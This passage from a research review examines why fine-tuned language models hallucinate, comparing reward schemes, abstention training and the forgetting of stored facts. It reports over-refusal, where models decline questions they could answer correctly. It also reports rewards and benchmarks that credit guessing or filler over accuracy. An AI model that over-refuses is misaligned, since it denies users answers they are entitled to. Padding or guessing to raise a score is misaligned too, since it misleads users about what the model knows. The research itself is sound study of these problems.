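This is better than −3 but worse than 0, so a model with no knowledge should guess under the first scheme and abstain under the second. A blind guess on TriviaQA is almost never right, but even if it were right only once in 100 times, its average reward would be −2.95, which is still slightly better than −3. Under the first scheme, then, guessing never earns less than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

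The models behaved as predicted. On familiar questions, they mostly answered correctly under either scheme. As the questions became less familiar, the models trained with the first scheme guessed more and those trained with the second abstained more. Kang and colleagues had first used SFT to teach the models to abstain on 50% of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA questions, which gave RL some abstentions to reinforce.

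Most real questions fall somewhere between known and unknown. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward for giving it is

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

Under the second scheme, answering therefore has a positive expected reward only if *p* is above 0.6. A model that is 70% sure gains 0.5 on average by answering, while one that is 40% sure loses 1. This cut-off is higher than the one Kang and colleagues used for familiarity on TriviaQA. They counted a question that the base model answered correctly 7 times out of 12 as familiar, but a model that maximized its expected reward would abstain on it, because the success rate is only 58%.

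*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives the general rule. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, a model should answer only when its confidence is above

λ ÷ (1 + λ)

Halving the rewards in the second scheme gives λ = 1.5 and the same threshold of 60%. The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help (a threshold of 50%) and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis (99%). With λ = 0, a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so the model should always answer. This is the usual reward in RL on tasks with checkable answers, and it encourages guessing for the same reason as the first scheme. *TruthRL* (2025) uses λ = 1 so that abstaining scores better than a wrong answer.

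Training may not reach the behaviour that earns the most under this rule. *KARL* (2026) describes a model that ended up always abstaining under a fixed reward of this kind. The RL method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every response in the group is "I don't know", they all score the same and the model stops learning, even if it could have answered some of the questions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and a training schedule that avoids this. Its experiments used small models on an artificial task, a coding task and school mathematics, so its predictions may not hold for large models or open-ended answers.

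### Reward models that lack the facts

RL on long answers needs a score for every answer the model writes, and looking up each claim is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. A reward model also has limited stored knowledge, and Kang and colleagues tested how it scores answers that it lacks the knowledge to evaluate.

Reward models were trained to give correct answers a score of 1 and wrong answers a score of 0. Half the familiar training examples were correct in both versions of the experiment, while the unfamiliar ones were all correct in the first version and all wrong in the second. As the test examples became less familiar, the scores drifted towards 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, regardless of whether the answers were right.

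For long answers, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so a claim is worth including only if it has at least a 60% chance of being true. Including a claim with a 30% chance should lower the score by 1.5 points on average, but if the reward model overestimates the chance as 80%, the model gains 1 point and learns to make more such claims. Kang and colleagues expected overestimates to do more harm than underestimates because they encourage claims that are probably false, while underestimates teach the model to leave out true ones.

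The researchers compared two reward models, both built on Llama 2 7B. The standard one learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model. Many of these answers presumably contained true claims that Llama could not verify, which would teach the reward model to give unfamiliar claims high scores. The same problem arises when a model is fine-tuned on answers from a better-informed demonstrator, but here it affects the reward model.

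The other reward model, called conservative, learned from answers that Llama itself wrote after fine-tuning on the task. When Llama writes about something unfamiliar, most of its claims are false, so the unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores. Each reward model had 10,000 training examples per task, labeled with the automatic version of FActScore.

The tasks were to write a biography of a given person and to describe the premise of a given film or book. Kang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, then continued with RL using one of the two reward models. The table shows the average share of claims that were true:

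| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

On unfamiliar prompts, the standard reward model scored answers far too high, while the conservative one did not. The two RL models made about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the conservative reward model made fewer false ones, so a larger share of its claims were true. For the prompt *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets. This answer is vaguer and much closer to the truth, although the show was a television programme rather than a series of films.

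The improvement may come partly from a difference in training data, not only from the low scores for unfamiliar claims. The conservative reward model learned from answers like the ones it would judge during RL, whereas the standard one learned from another model's writing, so the conservative one could have been more accurate in general. A cleaner test would train both reward models on the same model's answers and change only the scores of the unfamiliar ones. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final results, so any mistakes it makes would affect both.

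Later work shows further weaknesses in reward models and factuality rewards. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models have more trouble with errors that language models make naturally than with those they make on instruction. A reward model that does well on planted errors may therefore still miss the natural ones it is meant to catch. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several published rewards credited length, format or brevity instead of factual accuracy. One of them scored true but irrelevant claims almost as highly as relevant ones, so a model could raise its score with filler. The reward used by Kang and colleagues also credits any true claim, so it is open to the same problem.

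### Invented details in long answers

The dog called Sam is hard to explain as a strictly blind guess. Since P(*y*) does not depend on the prompt, a model that followed it would draw from the same set of plots for every unfamiliar title and would not tend to name the main character after the title. The model evidently used what it could from the prompt and made up the rest.

One way to repair the hypothesis is to let the guess depend on what the model can still infer from the question, such as the kind of fact it concerns or the likely nationality of a name. This closely resembles Gao's account of imitation, in which the model guesses the missing information and then writes as if it had it. The revised hypothesis can explain the dog example, but its predictions are less precise. It implies that a model copies the amount of detail in its unfamiliar examples, but not necessarily the details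 themselves.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that the fallback depends on the question. They invented people, companies, places and other subjects, and asked four instruction-tuned models 200 questions about each of 15 kinds of fact. The right response was always to abstain. The rate of invented answers varied with the kind of fact, whereas a model with one fallback for everything it did not know should have abstained about equally often on every kind.

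It was higher for relations that are more linear. Inside a model, lists of numbers represent the subject of a question, **s**, and the answer, **o**. For each relation, Lu and colleagues looked for a single matrix *W* and vector **b** that would turn any subject into its answer:

**ô** = *W***s** + **b**

Lu and colleagues measured linearity on real subjects left out of the fitting, by how much closer in direction the prediction **ô** was to the true answer than **s** had been. The correlation between linearity and the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. They suggest that such a formula gives a model a plausible answer even for a subject that does not exist. For example, one model placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius and the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. The relation between a company and its chief executive is less linear, and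 for the invented company Dalete Systems the answer was an invented name, Golan Vekstein.

The first two answers could still be blind guesses about constellations and countries in general. That would fit Dang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar examples mostly harm answers to questions of the same kind. Linear relations may also have fewer plausible answers, though Lu and colleagues found that this did not explain the whole correlation. The correlation was about as strong in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (0.81), so the pattern comes at least partly from pre-training. The study did not vary the fine-tuning data, so it is an indirect test of the hypothesis.

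Some inventions in longer text seem almost independent of the input. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B on about 1,000 artificial examples of financial writing, then had it summarise 240 financial texts. The share of summaries with invented sums of money rose from 5.4% to 82.5%, and to 90.8% in a version also trained on financial questions and calculations. Certain figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", recurred across summaries of unrelated texts, appearing in up to 37–50% of outputs. When the source contained no absolute amounts, the fine-tuned models invented some in at least 90% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the original model.

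This resembles blind guessing, since the models inserted commonly used figures where they had nothing to report. But the models were summarising rather than recalling stored facts, and Li and Liu did not sort the training examples by familiarity. The models may just have memorised phrases common in financial writing.

### After the model has memorised the examples

A blind guess lowers the loss on unfamiliar examples only until the model memorises their individual answers, which it can do with enough training. Kang and colleagues compared finished models rather than stages of training, so their results do not show whether a model still falls back on the blind guess after memorising those answers.

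*How do language models learn facts?* followed a small model as it was trained from scratch on artificial biographies. The model first learned how common each birthplace, employer and other attribute was in the whole population. Its loss then stayed level for a long time at the value expected from guessing with these frequencies and no knowledge of any individual. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people to learn about.

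Once the model began to learn about individuals, its overconfidence about unseen people raised its loss on them above what it would have been if the model had ignored their names. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. If the model ignores the name and gives each a probability of 0.01, its loss is about 4.61. If it instead gives one arbitrary city 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the others, its average loss is about 5.24. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, so its confidence still gave some indication of whom it did not know.

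In this experiment, the model's answers matched the blind guess before memorisation but not after it. The later errors depended on the name, perhaps because the model treated a new name like similar ones it had learned. A pre-trained model that has already learned many facts may behave differently during fine-tuning, but the result suggests that the hypothesis applies best to short fine-tuning, when the model has not yet learned most of the unfamiliar examples.

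Kaplan and colleagues taught a pre-trained model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the countries of a million invented places until it had memorised them all, then tested whether it could still locate real places. The share it could locate fell by 38–41 percentage points when the invented names resembled real ones and by about 4 points when they were random codes. Whether the trained answers were real countries, invented countries or codes made almost no difference. This suggests that the model was not falling back on the answers it had trained on, because changing them should then have had a larger effect.

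The hypothesis concerns questions that the model could never answer, so this does not refute it. The real places were highly familiar, so Kang and colleagues would expect the model to keep locating them correctly. Blind guessing may therefore explain a model's answers about unfamiliar people, but the loss of facts it could previously recall needs another explanation.

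## Training a model to say that it does not know

A developer can keep unfamiliar questions in the training data and change their answers to "I don't know", instead of removing the questions. Kang and colleagues found that a model then learns to abstain selectively, provided that the developer changes the answers to questions the model cannot answer and not to a random selection. The main drawback is over-refusal, in which the model abstains on questions it could have answered correctly.

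### Sorting questions and writing new answers

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed an early method of this kind:

1. Ask the base model every question in the training set once.
2. Put the question in the "certain" set if the model's answer matches the dataset's, and otherwise in the "uncertain" set.
3. Keep the dataset's answer, add a line asking whether the model is sure, and finish with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set.

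After ordinary SFT on this data, the model answers a question and then states whether it is sure. The demonstrations still contain the unfamiliar facts, so SFT still trains the model to produce them. A variant avoids this by replacing the answer with an expression of doubt.

A single attempt is a rough test of knowledge, since one lucky guess makes a question "certain". Another variant takes ten answers to each question and calculates their entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the ten giving a particular answer. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". This sorting needs no answer key, but a misconception that the model repeats every time counts as certain.

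Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the correct ones. On factual questions from subject areas absent from the training data, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary SFT. The 7-billion version scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary SFT (78.1). On three sets of unanswerable questions, R-Tuned models refused 87–99% of the time, compared with 1–35% after ordinary SFT, but a model that refused every question would score 100% on that test.

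Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured over-refusal directly. They took ten answers from Llama 2 Chat 13B, a finished assistant, to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions, and compared several ways of turning them into demonstrations:

| Method | Demonstrated answer |
|---|---|
| Absolute | One of the model's correct answers if it gave any, otherwise an apology for being unable to answer |
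| Confidence | The same, but correct answers open with a statement of confidence, such as "I'm about 90% confident" |
| Multisample | All ten answers, with an apology in place of each wrong one |

Suppose three of the ten answers are correct. Absolute trains the model to give a correct answer, and Confidence trains it to add that it is about 30% confident. Multisample produces three training examples with the correct answer and seven with an apology, so the model learns to abstain most of the time on facts it recalls unreliably.

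### Measuring false refusals

Yang and colleagues compared each model's responses before and after training. Their prudence score covers questions that the model failed to answer correctly both times, and gives the share on which it now abstains. Their over-conservativeness score covers questions that it used to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it now abstains. The honesty score combines them:

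honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

On new TriviaQA questions, the results were:

| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| None, but the prompt permits abstention | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Ordinary SFT with correct answers | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, expressed in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
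| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Multisample had the highest honesty score, 75.9%, but that score weights the two rates equally regardless of how many questions each covers. The original model answered about 74 of every 100 questions correctly. Multisample abstained on 15.9% of those, which is about 12 false refusals, and on 67.7% of the others, which is at most 18 justified ones. Accuracy fell by less than 12 points partly because any response containing the correct answer counts as correct, even if it also includes an apology.

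Another test of whether unfamiliar answers do harm used 1,000 questions that the original model answered correctly every time. Accuracy on these questions fell to 87.7% after ordinary SFT and 95.9% after Absolute. The two methods trained on the same questions, and the training sets differed only in the answers to the roughly 25% that the model did not know. SFT used the correct answers and Absolute used an apology. This is good evidence that the unfamiliar answers caused the larger drop in accuracy after SFT, although the dataset's answers may also have differed in style from the model's own.

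### The cost in correct answers

The SliCK study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, also tested relabelling. It took the training set that was half Unknown and changed the answer to every Unknown question to "I don't know". With early stopping, accuracy on the questions that the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model now answered only 58.7% of them. As shares of all test questions, the results were:

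| Answers to Unknown training questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct facts | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling reduced correct answers by 6.7 per 100 questions and wrong answers by 34.6. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good, which is surely true for most factual uses.

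Relabelling also largely prevented the damage from long training. After 50 epochs, accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8%. The model answered slightly fewer questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by about 2 points, compared with 4.2 points without relabelling. Relabelling probably helped because the model had to learn one phrase instead of some 3,000 facts. The study suggests that relabelling may be the most promising of its remedies, but it tested only one model and only short answers.

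### Can imitation teach a model when to abstain?

According to The Decoder, Schulman said in the 2023 talk that demonstrations can teach a model to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, but not when to do so. He expected RL to teach those "behavioral boundaries".

This is true of demonstrations written by people who do not know what the model knows, because their "I don't know" reflects their own knowledge. But the methods above take their labels from the model's own answers. If SFT had taught only the phrase, the model would abstain about equally often whether or not it could answer. After Multisample training, it abstained on 67.7% of the questions it could not answer and 15.9% of those it previously could. Imitation can therefore teach a model roughly when to abstain, if the labels match what that model knows.

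Schulman said that demonstrations should ideally match the model's knowledge, and that the people writing them usually cannot tell what the model knows. Sampling the model's answers repeatedly partly solves this problem for short questions, but it has to be done again for every new base model. The resulting labels can also become outdated, because they describe the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change which facts it recalls.

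### Tests that reward guessing

Developers may undo this training if they use tests that penalise abstention to choose between models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test rewards guessing if it scores an abstention no higher than a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

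They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*, along with the scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold *t* of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. A model scored with this penalty should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, according to the rule in *Honesty over Accuracy*.

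Other researchers had already penalised wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, no single model is best for both small and large penalties, because a model suited to a small penalty will guess too often under a large one. With a stated threshold, one model can adjust its behaviour to each question. Testers can check whether it does by comparing its correct and wrong answers at several thresholds.

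They also want this rule in the main benchmarks, including tests of software repair, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the best-known rankings reward guessing. They base this argument on the arithmetic of scoring, not on an experiment showing that developers would respond. *TruthRL* does, however, illustrate the conflict between maximizing accuracy and avoiding wrong answers. One version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a reward that treated abstentions as errors, answered 36.7% of questions correctly and 63.3% wrongly. Another, trained with a reward that put abstentions between correct and wrong answers, got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the first model ahead.

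### Reinforcement learning with credit for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training reinforces answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same question. Suppose a group of eight contains five wrong answers, two correct ones and one abstention. The average is −3/8, so training makes the abstention more likely. With five correct answers and two wrong ones, the average is +3/8, so training makes the abstention less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its wrong answers currently outnumber its correct ones, without labels prepared in advance.

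The paper compares this with a version of R-Tuning that changes an answer to "I don't know" only if none of 256 sampled answers was correct. These are averages over four sets of questions, with no search results in the prompt:

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B, correct | Qwen 2.5 7B, wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, correct | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| SFT with correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
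| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 9.8% | 11.3% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| RL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

SFT with "I don't know" labels eliminated more than half of Qwen's correct answers, even though the rule for assigning the labels was strict. RL produced about as few wrong answers as SFT and nearly twice as many correct ones. For Llama, RL produced fewer wrong answers and more correct ones than SFT. Adding the 256-sample labels to the RL reward did not help, which the paper attributes to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge boundary moved.

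The size of the reward for abstaining matters a great deal. In *TruthRL*, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 for models that could use search results reduced wrong answers on one test from 19.4% to 15.8%, but also reduced correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards can prevent many errors without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained models to use a search tool, a reward of just 0.05 made models refuse 99.9% of the time when RL started from scratch. In the same paper, SFT produced too few refusals, with rates stuck at around 10–13%.

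Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, propose a remedy for the collapse into constant abstention that *KARL* also describes. They give 1 point for a correct answer, *c* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, with *c* between 0 and 1. As a model comes close to always abstaining, the adjustments to its parameters shrink towards zero, so they replace the average reward with

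(1 − *c*) × log P(correct) + *c* × log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm falls steeply as P(correct) approaches zero, so rare correct answers get a large weight. With *c* = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a standard RL method learned to abstain on every training problem. When trained with the new objective instead, the same model solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

Arora and colleagues also trained one model to follow five instructions, each paired with a different value of *c*. The least cautious instruction was to always attempt an answer, and the most cautious was to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". These instructions resemble the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose, but use words instead of numbers. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time under the least cautious instruction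 and 8.9% under the most cautious one. The share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

The model was still less cautious than its reward implied. At the most cautious setting, *c* = 0.8, an answer is worth giving only if it is at least 80% likely to be correct, but the figures imply that at most two thirds of the model's answers were correct. The objective encourages some of this guessing. If an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *q* below *c*, the objective is highest when the model answers a fraction (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *q*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, that is a quarter of the time, whereas the average reward would be highest if the model always abstained.

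### Transfer to new topics

R-Tuning also improved average precision on a dataset absent from training, so Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. Yang and colleagues tested their models on questions about scientific papers too recent for them to know. Models trained with the Confidence and Multisample methods abstained on 80–87% of these questions, while the Absolute model abstained on only 34%. But on a second set of general-knowledge questions, the over-conservativeness of the Multisample model rose from 15.9% to 24.4%. That of the model trained to express confidence in words rose less, from 10.7% to 13.6%. Neither method noticeably changed ratings for tasks such as summarising and creative writing.

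A model trained to say "I don't know" to factual questions can fail badly on a different kind of task. *TruthRL* trained models on factual questions and then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83.0%. After SFT with "I don't know" labels, it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while after RL it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. But SFT with only correct answers also reduced the share solved to 16.3%, with no abstentions. Training on short answers had probably stopped the model from working through the problems. After SFT on its own written reasoning, some of which ended in "I don't know", the model still solved 79.5%. The form of the demonstrations therefore seems to explain much of the gap between SFT and RL on this test.

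RL does not always transfer better than SFT. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen models on questions about dates and periods, each with a document that might or might not contain the answer. They then tested the models on SQuAD, which also supplies a passage with each question and includes 1,531 unanswerable questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model abstained on 1,266 of these before training, on 1,052 after SFT and on only 11 after RL. It was far too cautious before training, also refusing 1,047 answerable questions, and RL nearly eliminated those refusals too. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT raised correct abstentions from 193 to 1,062 and false refusals from 19 to 330.

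The reward in this study was up to 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a correct abstention, and 0 for a wrong answer or a false refusal. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, so guessing usually earned more points than abstaining. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, the model abstained on every question. A model can therefore learn how often abstention is rewarded in its training data rather than how to recognise when it lacks an answer.

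Reviews of earlier work also report mixed results. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) found that SFT for honesty often generalises poorly, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that later fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to abstain. Results for the mathematics model trained by Arora and colleagues are more encouraging. On AbstentionBench, which covers subjects such as history, geography and medicine, its score for abstaining at the right times rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the instructions became more cautious, compared with 0.590 for a finished Qwen assistant of the same size. However, many of the benchmark's questions are underspecified or have no answer, and a model can learn to spot such questions without learning which ordinary facts it doesn't know.

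## How new facts damage stored ones

A model that once placed Milan in Italy may place it in Greece after fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues attribute such errors to forgetting, in which storing new facts in a model's parameters during fine-tuning disturbs facts already stored there.

### Losing known facts

Kaplan and colleagues first repeated the SliCK study's mixture experiment on open models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, and held out other HighlyKnown questions for testing. The questions covered four relations from EntityQuestions: the country a place is in, capitals, the language of a work and a work's country of origin.

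In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93%. As it learned the Unknown answers, held-out accuracy fell to 78%, levelling off once it had learned nearly all of them. When the training set contained only HighlyKnown questions, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, training with Unknown examples left held-out accuracy 11–12 percentage points lower than training without them.

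Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less securely. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, it dropped from about 64% to 43% in the small model and by 18–19 points in the two larger ones. WeaklyKnown questions were an exception. The small model answered roughly 16% of them correctly before fine-tuning and about 14% after training on the mixture, but only 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown questions alone. Training only on the facts a model knows best can apparently make its weakest facts harder to recall.

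### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the loss:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The model learns to answer whether or not it has the fact | Similar damage from all unfamiliar facts, whatever their subjects are called |
| Capacity | New facts take up storage that old facts need | Damage to stored facts of every kind, growing with the number of new facts |
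| Interference | New facts disturb old ones that have similar internal representations | Damage mainly to facts whose subjects resemble the new ones |

To separate the three, they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B again, this time on invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place to a real country at random, and the question was always which country the place is in. The number of new places ranged from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all of them in every run.

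With random identifiers, accuracy on held-out real places fell by at most 4 points at any scale, compared with 39 points for a million name-like places. A further experiment with 10,000 places included two intermediate kinds of name, in which one or two pieces of a name-like name gave way to pieces of random identifiers:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Fall in held-out accuracy |
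|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here is the average cosine between the base model's representations of the new names and of real cities. Each representation is a list of numbers, and the cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities are measured in the base model, before fine-tuning, so the damage cannot have caused them. A developer could in principle use them to estimate which new facts carry the most risk.

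The representations of the held-out places also moved during training. Kaplan and colleagues measured this drift as 1 minus the cosine between a place's original representation and its current one, in a middle layer of the model. Drift reached about 5% in the first epoch, while the model was learning the question format, regardless of what the new names looked like. It stayed there when the new places had random identifiers, but rose to about 11% when they had name-like ones. Self-distillation, a remedy that keeps a model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy, held drift near 5% and prevented most of the forgetting. Drift and forgetting were correlated, but this does not establish that one causes the other.

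### Was there enough room?

A model should need about as much storage to remember the countries of a million random identifiers as those of a million name-like places. Only the name-like places did serious damage, so a shortage of storage cannot be the main cause in this experiment.

But the experiment may not have come close to filling the model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store 2–4 bits of information per parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters could store at least 3 billion bits. Recording which of 200 countries is the right one takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts would need less than 0.3% of that capacity. Pre-training may already have used much of the space, though, in which case even a small addition could displace something.

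Marek and colleagues found that training a model on more data can make it forget more when it is later fine-tuned. They pre-trained two small models, each with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, penalizing changes to each model's predictions on text it had generated itself. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained one could not. In a similar comparison of models with equal pre-training loss, the larger ones forgot less.

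These results concern how well a model predicts text in general, not whether it recalls particular facts. They suggest that limited capacity makes some forgetting unavoidable in small models with very long pre-training. Such models are common because they are cheap to run, and some were trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. When a model has spare capacity, something else must cause the forgetting.

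### Why similar subjects interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's stored facts as an associative memory, a single table of numbers that links subjects to answers. Each subject *x* has a key **k***ₓ*, which is its internal representation, and each answer *y* has an output direction **u***ᵧ*. The memory is a matrix *W*, built by adding together one product of an answer and a key for every stored fact. The score of an answer is

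score of *y* for *x* = **u***ᵧ* · (*W* **k***ₓ*)

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. All facts share the same matrix, so a training step on a new fact also changes the scores for old subjects:

change in the score of *y* for an old subject = η × (push towards *y*) × (**k**_new · **k**_old)

Here η is the learning rate, and the push depends on the new fact's answer and on what the model already predicts. The last factor, the overlap between the two subjects' keys, determines how much of the push reaches the old subject.

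For example, suppose a model scores Italy at 5.0 and Greece at 3.5 as the location of Milan, and each training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.5. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.6, each step also raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.3. After six steps, that score has risen by 1.8 to 5.3, above Italy's 5.0, so the model places Milan in Greece. If the new place's name is a random identifier whose key has an overlap of only 0.02 with Milan's, six steps add 0.06 and the model still places Milan in Italy.

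When the new places are in many different countries, the pushes on Milan partly cancel out. What remains is roughly random, and its typical size grows with the square root of

*S* = (number of new facts) × (their average squared overlap with the old subject)

A hundred new places with an overlap of 0.6 give *S* = 36. With an overlap of 0.02, it would take 90,000 new places to give the same *S*. The model loses an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. MaybeKnown facts presumably have smaller leads, which would explain why they were damaged more.

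The measured similarities fit this formula less well than the invented numbers do. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers would give an *S* of at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, *S* cannot exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. By this formula, the identifiers should have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Perhaps all the representations share a large common part that raises every similarity, and only the remainder affects interference.

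Kaplan and colleagues say that the theory predicts which conditions do more damage, but not how much. On these figures, it ranks them correctly only when the number of new facts is the same. The theory also treats keys as fixed during fine-tuning, but the drift measurements show that they move. It is best read as an illustration of how overlap could cause forgetting.

### The wording of the question

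Similar names cannot fully explain the damage. Dang and colleagues gave all their invented people an English first name and a Chinese surname, yet the damage was mostly limited to the attribute with unfamiliar examples. Familiar examples may have protected the other attributes, but the wording of the question may also be part of the key that retrieves a fact.

Dang and colleagues tested the effect of wording with tasks that require some reasoning, such as naming the field to which a person's major belongs. For each task they wrote variants with similar or different wording and with the same or a different meaning. They then trained models on the original task, with either familiar or unfamiliar people, and compared the results:

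| Test task | Share of words in common | Fall in performance due to unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Wording mattered much more than meaning. This also helps explain why unfamiliar facts in one reasoning task hurt performance on short factual questions more than on other reasoning tasks, even ones about the same attribute. The factual questions shared more words with the training examples.

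### Which parts of the model change

Dang and colleagues link the damage to reduced attention to the names in questions. But *How do language models learn facts?* found that attention patterns barely changed in a small model pre-trained on 64,000 invented people, even though the model's recall of these people collapsed within a few hundred steps of training on new ones.

The paper instead attributes the damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to work as a lookup table. It tests this with a tiny network that has no attention. The network learned 8,192 arbitrary pairs and then some new ones, and it lost the old pairs in much the same way. Kaplan and colleagues also found that updating only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as updating the whole model.

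These findings may be compatible because attention both determines which earlier tokens matter and carries information from them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles in a small model that was losing old facts. They traced about half of an early shift in its representations to the feed-forward layers and about half to the attention weights that carry information, but only 3% to the weights that direct attention. The penalty that Dang and colleagues used to limit forgetting restricted the output of the attention layers, which depends on both roles, so it may have worked by protecting the information carried rather than the direction of attention.

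*How do language models learn facts?* also tested whether learning more about people seen in pre-training is as harmful as learning about new people. It pre-trained a model on 8,000 people who appeared often and 120,000 who appeared rarely, then fine-tuned it on people from the rare group. Accuracy on that group rose from about 50% to almost 70%, without the rapid collapse that new people had caused. So a model can learn a lot during fine-tuning without such damage, as long as the subjects already appeared in pre-training.

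### Does interference rule out a habit of guessing?

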